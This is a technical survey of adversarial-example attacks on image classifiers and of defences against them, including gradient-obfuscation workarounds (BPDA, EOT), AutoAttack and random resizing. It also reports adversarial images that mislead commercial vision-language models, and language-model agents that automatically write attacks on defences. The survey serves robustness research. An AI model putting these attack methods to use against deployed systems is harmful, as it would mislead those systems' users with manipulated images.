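# Defences against adversarial examples, by the stage at which they act

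## Adversarial examples and the places where a defence can act

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a machine learning model give a wrong output. In image classification, where most of the research took place, the change is often too small for a person to notice, so a classifier may label a picture a truck when a person still sees a cat. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described the effect in deep neural networks in 2013, and researchers have proposed defences ever since. Some defences process the image before it reaches the model, others change how developers train the model, and others add components inside the network. The attacks come first here because a defence has to work against a capable attacker.

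### From pixels to probabilities

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store these as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale them to run from 0 to 1. A neural network passes the numbers through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. The last layer produces one score per class, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

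$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%, and the classifier outputs the first class.

Training uses a measure of error called the loss, usually cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct class. The training program calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. An attacker can hold the weights fixed and do the same calculation for the pixels. The result is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, written $\nabla_x L$. It consists of 3,072 numbers, one for each colour value, and each number is the rate at which the loss would rise as that value increased. To increase the loss, the attacker raises the colour values whose numbers are positive and lowers those whose numbers are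 negative. One forward and one backward pass through the network produce all 3,072 numbers.

### The perturbation budget

Researchers define "slightly" using a norm, a measure of the size of the change. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses the three common norms. The $L_0$ norm counts how many pixels differ from the original. The $L_2$ norm is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value, however many values change. The perturbation budget, $\varepsilon$ (epsilon), is the largest change the attacker may make under the chosen norm.

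On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the $L_\infty$ norm, or about 3% of the range from black to white. An attacker who uses all of it on every colour value alters all 1,024 pixels, and the change has an $L_\infty$ norm of 0.031 and an $L_2$ norm of 1.74. None of these norms matches human perception exactly, as Carlini and Wagner acknowledge. The budget also has to stay well below 0.5 per value, because with more than that an attacker can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which makes the task impossible. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) raise this objection in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* to an earlier evaluation that used a budget of 0.7.

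### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows how a 3% change can overturn a confident answer. Suppose it multiplies each of the 3,072 colour values by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs one class if the total is positive and the other if it is negative. The weights have an average size of 0.1, some positive and some negative. To raise the total as far as the budget permits, the attacker adds 8/255 to every value with a positive weight and subtracts 8/255 from every value with a negative one. Every change now pushes the same way (this ignores values that already sit at pure black or white):

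$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.1 \times 3{,}072 \approx 9.6$$

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect. If each value is raised or lowered at random with equal probability, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift grows with the square root of the number of values. If every weight is exactly 0.1 in size, that shift is $8/255 \times 0.1 \times \sqrt{3{,}072}$, or about 0.17. Suppose the classifier converts its total to a probability with the standard logistic function and starts out 99.2% confident. The random noise leaves it about 99.1% confident, whereas the attacker's perturbation makes it 99.2% confident of the wrong class.

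This argument comes from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which gives the worst-case shift as $\varepsilon m n$ for $n$ inputs and an average weight size of $m$. The advantage over random noise is a factor of $\sqrt{n}$, so it grows with image size. This factor is 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 518 for a 299 × 299-pixel colour image, the input size of the widely used classifier Inception v3.

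Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the linear explanation to apply, because designers choose almost linear components to make training easier. How far this explanation holds is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested its assumption that an image and its adversarial counterpart lie in a single region where the network is exactly linear. It found that they do not, and that the network was more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. However, Carlini and Wagner moved in a straight line from original images to the adversarial examples made by their own attack, and found that the logit of the wrong class rose almost linearly (a correlation above 0.9). Both results can be true, since a logit may rise almost linearly even if the line crosses many linear regions with slightly different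 slopes. The linear example is probably best taken as an account of why the number of inputs matters so much, since it does not fully explain what happens in a deep network.

### Three attacks

The linear view leads directly to the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in the same paper:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x, y))$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the adversarial example. The attacker keeps only the sign of each gradient entry and moves every colour value by the full budget in that direction. On a linear classifier with two classes, this is the best possible attack within an $L_\infty$ budget. On deep networks it only approximates the best attack, but that is often enough. With a budget of 0.1 on rescaled CIFAR-10 pixel values, the attack raised a convolutional network's error rate to 87.15%,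 and the network gave its wrong labels an average probability of 96.6%.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the step many times at a smaller size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t, y))\right)$$

The symbol $\Pi$ stands for projection. After each step, the attacker moves any pixel value that differs from the original by more than $\varepsilon$ back to the edge of the budget. The attacker recomputes the gradient at every step, so the attack can follow a curved loss surface that a single long step would overshoot. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from random points within the budget and used 20 steps of size 2/255 for their hardest test on CIFAR-10. To check whether the attack was missing much stronger adversarial examples, they restarted it 100,000 times on individual images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured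 that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The conjecture rests on experiments with the networks they examined, and they acknowledged that isolated stronger examples might exist.

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the problem around and looks for the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that produces a target class $t$ of the attacker's choice. Its $L_2$ version solves

$$\min_\delta \; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\left(\max_{i \neq t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

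subject to every pixel staying between 0 and 1. $Z$ denotes the logits. With $\kappa$ at zero, $f$ falls to zero once the target class has the highest logit; a larger $\kappa$ demands a wider lead and so a more confident mistake. The constant $c$ sets the balance between a small change and a successful one. Carlini and Wagner found it by binary search, looking for the smallest value that still worked, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value they tried.

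They chose this $f$ after comparing seven candidates, the best of which produced perturbations about a third the size of those from the worst. Part of the reason is that when a classifier is very confident, its softmax probabilities, unlike its logits, barely respond to small changes in the image. For one objective built on probabilities, the average gradient was $2^{-20}$ at the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example, so no single value of $c$ suited the whole search.

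FGSM uses the whole perturbation budget in one step. PGD takes many smaller steps within the same budget, recomputing the gradient at each one. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change instead of working within a fixed budget.

### What the attacker knows, and what accuracy measures

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly after a stated attack within a stated budget. The second figure depends on the attack as much as on the model. Mądry and colleagues measured one CIFAR-10 network, which they had trained to resist attack, in several ways at a budget of 8/255:

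| Attack | Attacker's access | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The network itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A separately trained copy | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | A copy trained only on unaltered images | 86.0% |

Robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound. A better attack can lower it, and only a mathematical proof can establish a floor.

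The middle column separates two kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker knows the model, its weights and the defence, and lacks only the random numbers that a randomised defence draws at test time. A black-box attacker can only query the model, or build the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. Transfer often works because different models tend to make the same mistakes on the same perturbed images, but its success varies greatly with the substitute. If Mądry and colleagues had tested their network only against the last attack in the table, it would have looked almost immune.

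Full knowledge also does little for an attacker who runs a standard attack that the defence happens to disrupt. An adaptive attack is designed after the defence is fixed, using knowledge of how it works. Some defences cause gradient masking, in which the model gives no useful gradient although adversarial examples still exist. Attackers can respond by computing gradients through a smooth stand-in for the defence (Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA) or by averaging gradients over many random draws (Expectation over Transformation, or EOT).

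### The stages at which defences act

Six kinds of defence cover the main options for an image classifier.

| Stage | Defence | What it changes | Must the classifier be retrained? | Cost at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Random resizing and padding | The size and position of the image, at random | No | Very small |
| Before the model | Compression and decompression | Fine detail in the pixel values | No | Small |
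| Before the model | Rebuilding with a generative model | The whole image, which gives way to a generated near-copy | No, but the generative model needs its own training | High, often many passes through a second network |
| During training | Adversarial training | The training images, and through them the weights | Yes, at several times the usual cost | None |
| During training | Defensive distillation | The training labels, which become another network's probabilities | Yes, after training a first network | None |
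| Inside the network | Layers that add noise | The values passing between layers | Usually | Small for one pass, more when averaging several |

*Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers on robots and other physical systems, instead divides defences for vision into robust training and robust inference. Robust inference includes both processing inputs and checking the model's outputs, such as by comparing its predictions across several versions of an image.

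The stage at which a defence acts determines who can use it. A company that buys a finished classifier can compress images before submitting them, but it cannot retrain the weights. The stage matters less to a white-box attacker, who can attack the whole pipeline if they can obtain a useful gradient through it. Compression followed by a classifier is still a function from pixels to logits, and so is a classifier with noisy layers.

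### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems such as vision-language models, which take an image and a text prompt and answer in text, are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Many of these models use an image encoder like CLIP, which is trained on captioned pictures to give an image and its caption similar embeddings (lists of numbers that represent their content). An attacker can run PGD on freely available CLIP models, replacing the classification loss with a measure of how closely the image's embedding matches that of some other picture or phrase.

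Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, did this at the usual budget of 8/255 and sent the results to six production models whose weights they did not use. In one test they altered eight photographs of well-documented historical events, among them the Apollo 11 moon landing, to push each towards the phrase "fake news". They asked every model five times per image whether the event was real, which gave only 40 answers per model. Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview called the events fake in every answer and Grok 4.2 did so in 97.5%. The rate was 67.5% for both GPT 5.4 and Llama 4 Maverick, 47.5% for Qwen 3.6 Plus and 37.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A larger test used 90 pairings of ten public figures and altered one person's photograph so that its embedding resembled the other's. Four models failed to name the person shown in 84% to 96% of cases,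 but they named the attacker's chosen substitute in only 22% to 54%.

The attack had limits. Zhang and colleagues chose their source and target images by hand, and the noise could be visible at high resolution. Pictures with prominent text, such as medicine boxes, required a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times the usual one.

Other measurements show the same weakness, though its extent varies widely between models. In *DarkLLM* (2026), the existing method M-Attack produced the attacker's chosen content in image captions for 66% of attempts on GPT-4.1, 53% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 42% on Gemini 3 Flash and 34% on GPT-5-mini. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that simple transfer is less reliable against commercial systems than against open ones, so its tests on GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5.4 combined several substitute models with random variation of the input. Zhang and colleagues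 also used both techniques.

*Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos, 2025) found that PGD lowered the question-answering accuracy of both LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. Llama started with lower accuracy but lost less of it, so higher accuracy on ordinary images did not mean greater robustness. The difference between models was larger in *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026), where targeted attacks succeeded more than 45% of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at the larger budgets and about 2% of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may be resistant, or the attack may be poorly suited to it, and an adaptive attack would be needed to tell which.

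Hardening the image encoder has helped somewhat. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, 2026) found that, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, models with the original CLIP encoder were severely vulnerable and models with FARE and Sim-CLIP, two earlier hardened versions, were only modestly better. Encoders trained on adversarial examples throughout large-scale training on images and text transferred their robustness to the full model more successfully.

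## How attackers adapt to a defence

When an attack rarely succeeds, the model may be robust, or the attack may be failing for another reason, often that the gradient is useless. FGSM, PGD and the Carlini-Wagner attack all depend on the gradient, so a defence that makes it zero, random or misleading will stop all three. An attacker who can estimate in some other way which direction to change the input may still find adversarial examples.

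Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, named this problem obfuscated gradients, meaning gradient masking caused by a defence's design rather than learned by the network in training. They found three forms and proposed a technique to overcome each.

| Gradients | Typical cause | Technique |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered (missing or wrong) | A step with no useful derivative, such as rounding | BPDA |
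| Stochastic (different on every run) | Random changes to the image or the network at test time | EOT |
| Vanishing or exploding | A very long chain of calculations, such as an optimisation loop | Reparameterisation |

### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Many defences put a preprocessor $g$ in front of an existing classifier $f$, so that the whole system computes $f(g(x))$. The preprocessor might compress the image or round its colour values. The classifier still has to recognise the picture, so $g$ can change it only slightly, and $g(x) \approx x$. By the chain rule, the gradient of the whole system is

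$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) = J_g(x)^\top \, \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

$J_g(x)$ is the Jacobian, a table of the rates at which each output of $g$ responds to each input. For a rounding step, every rate is zero except exactly at the rounding thresholds, where no derivative exists. The whole product is therefore zero almost everywhere. BPDA replaces this one factor. Because $g(x) \approx x$, the attacker treats $g$ as the identity function, whose Jacobian is the identity matrix:

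$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

The attacker runs the image through the real preprocessor, computes the classifier's gradient at the processed image, and uses that gradient to change the original image.

A toy classifier shows how this works. It takes two colour values, rounds each to the nearest tenth, and computes the score $s = 3u_1 - 2u_2 - 0.6$ from the rounded values. A positive score means "cat". The attacker starts from a cat image with the values 0.465 and 0.335, and may change each by up to 0.03. Ordinary PGD computes a gradient of zero and never moves. BPDA gives a gradient of $(3, -2)$, so the attacker lowers the first value and raises the second, in steps of 0.01:

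| | Image | After rounding | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.465, 0.335) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| Step 1 | (0.455, 0.345) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.3 |
| Step 2 | (0.445, 0.355) | (0.4, 0.4) | −0.2 |

Rounding cancels the first step. The second step moves both values across a threshold, so rounding turns a total change of 0.02 into one of 0.1.

In a full-sized image these two effects roughly balance. Suppose a defence rounds each colour value to one of 16 levels, which lie 17/255 apart. If the original values are spread evenly between the thresholds, a change of 8/255 pushes a value across a threshold with probability 8/17, and rounding then moves it by 17/255. The average movement is 8/255, the same as without the defence. For the linear classifier in the previous section, with 3,072 inputs and weights of 0.1, the attack still shifts the output by about 9.6 on average, with a standard deviation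 of about 0.2. The classifier is therefore as easy to fool as before, even though rounding has removed the gradient.

The derivation is loose in this example because rounding keeps $g(x)$ close to $x$ but has a slope of 0, while the identity has a slope of 1. The identity approximates $g$ only over distances longer than a rounding step, so any single gradient may be wrong. Athalye and colleagues found that the errors average out over many iterations, although BPDA often needs more iterations than an ordinary attack.

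The technique also works on a layer in the middle of a network if the attacker can find a smooth function that approximates it. The attacker has to keep the real layer on the forward pass and use the smooth function only on the backward pass. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function on both passes, the attack became much weaker against one defence and failed entirely against another.

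### Stochastic gradients and EOT

Some defences apply a random transformation $t$, such as a random resizing, each time they classify an image. A perturbation that works for one draw may fail for the next, so the attacker maximises the average loss over the whole distribution $T$ of possible transformations. Suppose there are finitely many transformations and each has a fixed probability $p_t$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so

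$$\nabla_x \, \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[L(t(x))\right] = \nabla_x \sum_t p_t \, L(t(x)) = \sum_t p_t \, \nabla_x L(t(x)) = \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\left[\nabla_x L(t(x))\right]$$

The same exchange holds for continuous distributions under mild conditions. An attacker can easily estimate the right-hand side by drawing $k$ transformations, computing the gradient for each and taking the mean.

Averaging matters because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient entry. Suppose the gradient for one colour value is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. A single draw then has the correct sign 63% of the time, and the mean of 20 draws has it 93% of the time. Averaging 20 draws takes 20 times as much computation per step, but this gives the defence little protection. Athalye and colleagues point out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does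 not make a defence more robust.

Attackers can combine EOT with BPDA when a defence is both random and non-differentiable, and both techniques remain in use. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested simple image defences for an AI agent that works from web-shop pages, on a sample of about 60 cases. Against an attacker who did not know the defence, the agent's accuracy was 40.0% with JPEG compression and 39.6% with added Gaussian noise. An adaptive attack reduced accuracy to 8.3% with compression, by using BPDA, and to 12.1% with noise, by averaging over two draws per step.

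### Vanishing gradients and reparameterisation

A defence may also run a long optimisation loop on each image, for instance to find the closest picture that a generative model can produce. Under the chain rule, each pass multiplies the gradient by another factor. Over 200 passes, shrinking by 10% per pass makes the gradient more than a billion times smaller, while growing by 10% per pass makes it almost 200 million times larger.

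Reparameterisation avoids the loop. The attacker looks for a differentiable function $h$ whose outputs the defence leaves unchanged, so that $g(h(z)) = h(z)$ for every $z$. Substituting $x = h(z)$ gives

$$f(g(x)) = f(g(h(z))) = f(h(z))$$

The attacker can search over $z$ with ordinary gradients while keeping $h(z)$ within the perturbation budget. If the defence maps every image to the nearest output of a generative model, that model can serve as $h$. The method works only if the defence leaves the images $h$ produces unchanged. If the defence's search for the nearest output is imperfect, it may alter them and accidentally undo the attack. The attacker can then fall back on BPDA.

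### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five results that suggest an evaluation has run into masked gradients:

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** PGD can take many steps where FGSM takes one, so it should do at least as well. If it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
- **Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks.** A white-box attacker can do everything that a black-box attacker can.
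- **Attacks without a perturbation limit sometimes fail.** With no limit, the attacker could simply swap in a picture of something else, so accuracy should fall to zero.
- **Random sampling succeeds where gradients fail.** Trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget should not turn up adversarial examples that a gradient-based attack missed.
- **A larger budget does not help the attacker.** Success should rise clearly as the budget grows.

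Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, converts each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against their own white-box attack, at a budget of 0.031. Black-box adversarial examples, made on a separate model, reduced accuracy to 67%, a sign that the white-box attack was weak. Athalye and colleagues reduced it to 30% using BPDA, with a smooth ramp in place of each jump from zero to one. In the same study, a network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples without the encoding kept 47% accuracy. The encoding made the network less robust because the weak attack used in training did not produce the stronger adversarial examples.

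The signs are useful for catching a bad evaluation, but a defence can pass all five and still be weak.

### Twenty-two defences

Athalye and colleagues applied their techniques to nine papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. They chose papers that claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. Seven of the nine relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of these defences completely and the seventh partially, under the conditions stated in each paper. Without added adversarial training, the six ended at 9% accuracy or lower. The two papers whose claims survived both used adversarial training.

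Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defences tested with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They examined thirteen recent defences from three leading conferences and found stronger attacks on every one. Most of the defences added no robustness over a baseline model. The sample was not random, since they chose defences that illustrated different ideas, but they made the selection before they knew the results.

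Tramèr and colleagues needed no new technique this time. The original evaluations often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Some left the preprocessing out of the attack. Others optimised a loss that could reach its maximum without the model being fooled. Tramèr and colleagues mostly simplified the attacks. They applied ordinary gradient descent to the whole defence, chose a loss that rose only when the attack came closer to working, and added complications only if that failed. Against several defences that try to detect adversarial examples, they altered the image until the network's internal values matched those of a normal image from another class, so a detector that inspects those values would have little evidence of the attack.

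One of the thirteen defences, k-winners-take-all, disrupts gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change in the image alters which values are kept, so the output changes abruptly and its gradient is of little use to an attacker. In cases like this, a black-box attack that only compares scores can work better than one that follows gradients.

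Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no one can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences.

### AutoAttack

A fixed test can still catch many weak defences. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into AutoAttack, which requires no tuning. A defence fails on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

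| Attack | How it searches | Change for randomised defences |
|---|---|---|
| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with an automatic step size, for 100 steps | Average 20 gradients per step |
| APGD with the DLR loss | The same, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn | Average 20 gradients, with no target class |
| FAB | Looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary between classes | Leave it out |
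| Square Attack | Tries random changes to square patches, for 5,000 queries without gradients | Average 20 runs per trial, with 1,000 trials |

APGD starts with a step size of twice the perturbation budget. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss or if the best result has stopped improving. After each halving, it restarts from the best point so far.

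The DLR (difference of logits ratio) loss corrects a weakness of cross-entropy. For correct class $y$, logits $z$ and probabilities $p$, the cross-entropy gradient is

$$\nabla_x L = (p_y - 1)\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x z_i$$

When the classifier is almost certain of the correct class, $p_y$ is close to 1 and every other probability is close to 0, so every term almost vanishes. Anyone can produce this effect by multiplying the logits by a large constant. If the logits 4, 1 and 0 become 400, 100 and 0, the classifier makes the same decision. But the wrong classes now have probabilities of about $e^{-300}$ or less, which standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, and the gradient disappears. The DLR loss divides out the scale:

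$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{w - z_y}{a - b}$$

Here $w$ is the highest logit of any wrong class, and $a$ and $b$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. Both sets of logits give −0.75. The choice of loss can determine the result. One CIFAR-10 network had 89.48% accuracy against APGD with cross-entropy but 0% with DLR.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic models from published defences. For 48 of them, robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported, by more than 10 percentage points in 13 cases and more than 30 in eight. The k-winners-take-all defence had a robust accuracy of 18.5%, compared with the 52.4% originally reported. FAB did not fool this network on any additional images, while Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 20.4%, lower than any of the three gradient-based attacks did.

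The standard version of AutoAttack assumes that a model always gives the same output for the same image. Randomised defences break that assumption, which can make the attacks fail. A single gradient may point the wrong way, and Square Attack may keep a useless change because of one lucky draw. FAB stops at or very near the boundary between classes, where the next random draw can easily restore the correct answer. With the changes in the table, AutoAttack lowered the reported accuracy in all nine tests of randomised defences, by more than 10 points in seven. Robust accuracy measured with the standard version is therefore unreliable for randomised defences. Even for deterministic models, Croce and Hein recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test and advise adding attacks designed for the defence.

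### Testing every budget at once

AutoAttack measures robust accuracy at one budget, and a model that leads at 8/255 may fall behind at 12/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates accuracy at every budget. It uses minimum-norm attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that fools the model, as the Carlini-Wagner attack does. If an image's smallest known adversarial perturbation has size $d$, the image counts as correctly classified at every budget below $d$. One run over the test images therefore gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest $d$ for each image gives a tighter estimate.

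Scionis and colleagues chose attacks from a pool by repeatedly giving more computation to whichever attack improved the result most per query, where a query is one forward or backward pass through the model. They used 17 models to build sets of attacks that use 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries, then tested the sets on 13 other models. At AutoAttack's usual budgets, the largest set did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 models in the $L_2$ norm and on 10 in the $L_1$ norm, which adds up the absolute changes. In the $L_\infty$ norm, which the usual CIFAR-10 test uses at 8/255, it did so on only five, and AutoAttack was ahead by an average of 0.2 points using at most 6,691 queries.

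Its advantage is in comparing defences. When Scionis and colleagues varied the $L_2$ budget on CIFAR-10, 17 of 20 models moved at least five places in AutoAttack's ranking. The model that came first in their own $L_\infty$ ranking was in the bottom half for each of the other norms.

All the attacks in the pool use gradients, so they cannot properly test a defence that obfuscates gradients, as Scionis and colleagues acknowledge. AutoAttack includes Square Attack, which does not use gradients, for such cases.

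### Automating the search for an attack

Language-model agents can also automate attacks, by reading a defence's code and writing an attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) measured how well agents did this without human help. They screened more than 600,000 papers for defences with public code and got the code from 46 papers running, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be easy to analyse. An agent was counted as breaking a defence if it cut accuracy to less than half the accuracy on clean inputs.

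In the March 2025 results, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real defences. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the figures were 54% and 21%. The agents worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent got 31 of the 51 real defences to run in a usable form, made 22 differentiable, attacked 13 with FGSM and broke 11 with PGD. Half of its 40 failures therefore came at the first stage, from software problems such as complicated preprocessing code. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an old version of the TensorFlow library. When a defence obfuscated its gradients, the agents followed the useless gradient and never found a fix.

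By July, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) had added newer models to *AutoAdvExBench*. Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real defences, and the strongest combination of agents broke 37%. Some of the defences already had published attacks that the models might have seen in training, although giving an agent the attack paper in earlier tests had not helped it much. These scores are more than a year old and probably understate what current agents can do. For attacks on language models, *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that repeatedly proposed, tested and revised algorithms until the algorithms outperformed more than 30 existing methods.

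## Random resizing and padding of the input

One way to protect a classifier is to change each image at random, so that an attacker cannot know exactly which pixels the classifier will receive. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2017) did this in *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* by resizing the image slightly and placing it at a random position in a larger frame.

### How the method works

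The classifiers in their experiments normally take images of 299 × 299 pixels. For each image, the defence follows three steps:

1. Pick a random whole number $r$ from 299 to 330 and resize the image to $r \times r$ pixels.
2. Place the result at a random position in a 331 × 331 frame and fill the border with zeros.
3. Classify the framed image.

A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the whole image, so it can accept a slightly larger image without retraining. Xie and colleagues kept the range of sizes narrow because larger changes would reduce accuracy on clean images.

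An image with side $r$ has $332 - r$ possible horizontal positions in the frame and as many vertical ones. This gives $33^2 = 1{,}089$ placements for the smallest size but only $2^2 = 4$ for the largest. The total over all 32 sizes is

$$\sum_{r=299}^{330} (332-r)^2 = \sum_{k=2}^{33} k^2 = \frac{33 \times 34 \times 67}{6} - 1 = 12{,}528$$

### Why a small shift can undo an attack

Xie and colleagues expected the defence to work best against iterative attacks, which adjust a perturbation over many steps to suit one network and one exact grid of pixels. The perturbation may therefore fail when either changes.

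A toy classifier shows how much a shift of one pixel can matter. It computes a score from a row of 300 pixels, using weights that are the sum of two patterns. The fine pattern has a size of 0.1 and changes sign at every pixel, while the coarse pattern has a size of 0.05 and changes sign every 20 pixels. The attacker wants to raise the score and may change each pixel by 8/255. The gradient has the same signs as the fine pattern, because that pattern is larger, so an ordinary attack copies it. If the defence then moves the image by one pixel, every change meets a weight of the wrong sign:

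| Perturbation follows | Change in score, original position | Change in score, moved one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| The fine pattern | +0.94 | −0.94 |
| The coarse pattern | +0.47 | about +0.42 |

The coarse perturbation is half as strong in the original position, but it works in both. An attacker who averages the gradient over the two positions will find it, because the fine pattern cancels out.

### The original tests

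Xie and colleagues chose 5,000 images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, that all four of their test networks classified correctly, so clean accuracy started at 100%. The defence lowered it to 97.3% on Inception-v3 and to between 98.3% and 99.3% on the other three.

The tests used FGSM, the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly treats the classifier as linear to find the smallest change that crosses into another class. They also varied what the attacker knew. In the simplest scenario, the attacker did not know about the defence and attacked the original network. In another, the attacker knew about it and attacked the network with one fixed pattern, the unresized image in the centre of the frame. In the hardest, the attacker tried to fool 21 fixed patterns at once, made from five sizes placed in the corners and the centre. One of those sizes, 331, fills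 the whole frame and never occurs in the defence, so the attack covered only 20 of the 12,528 real patterns. This last test took a lot of computation, so it was run on 500 images.

Accuracy on Inception-v3 was as follows:

| Attack | No defence | Defence, attacker unaware | Defence, attacker uses one pattern | Defence, attacker uses 21 patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, 2/255 | 33.2% | 65.1% | 63.8% | 41.2% |
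| FGSM, 10/255 | 33.0% | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| DeepFool | 0% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0% | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |

The defence almost completely stopped the Carlini-Wagner attack when the attacker used no pattern or only one, but it gave much weaker protection against FGSM. Xie and colleagues attributed this difference to iterative attacks overfitting to one model. Another possible reason is that DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack both minimise the change to the image, while FGSM always uses its full budget. Like FAB in AutoAttack, attacks that minimise the change can stop just past the boundary between two classes, where a slight disturbance may restore the correct answer. Xie and colleagues did not test an iterative attack that also uses its full budget, such as PGD, which would have helped to separate the two explanations.

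Very small changes were enough to disrupt the iterative attacks. In one experiment, the attacker fooled the classifier on three of the four possible placements of a 330-pixel image in the 331-pixel frame. Xie and colleagues then tested the fourth placement, where accuracy under the Carlini-Wagner attack was 70.2%. When the defence instead enlarged the image by one pixel, accuracy was 97.8%.

### Attacking the whole distribution

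Xie and colleagues acknowledged that the strongest attack would consider every pattern. They did not try it because they thought fooling so many patterns at once was "computationally impossible" and "may not even converge". Their own results gave some reason to doubt this, since a Carlini-Wagner attack that considered 20 real patterns cut accuracy from about 97% to 63%.

An EOT attack needs only a fresh random sample of patterns at each step, not all 12,528. Athalye and colleagues used this method with a budget of 0.031 and reduced the accuracy of Inception-v3 to 0%, whereas FGSM had left it at 32.8% with a larger budget of 10/255 (about 0.039). The EOT attack also made the model assign every image to its randomly chosen target class.

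Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model misclassified the image ten times out of ten. This is a strict test for a randomised defence, because a perturbation that fooled the model on 90% of random draws would pass it only 35% of the time.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022) found in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* that the attack needs even less computation. The original attack averaged over 30 random patterns at each of 1,000 steps, which took 30,000 gradient computations per image. In their repeat of the evaluation, ordinary PGD succeeded on every image without averaging, using 200 steps and one random pattern per step. PGD adds up its steps, so changes that help under most patterns accumulate while the others tend to cancel. The attackers in the original tests missed this effect because they used the same fixed patterns throughout.

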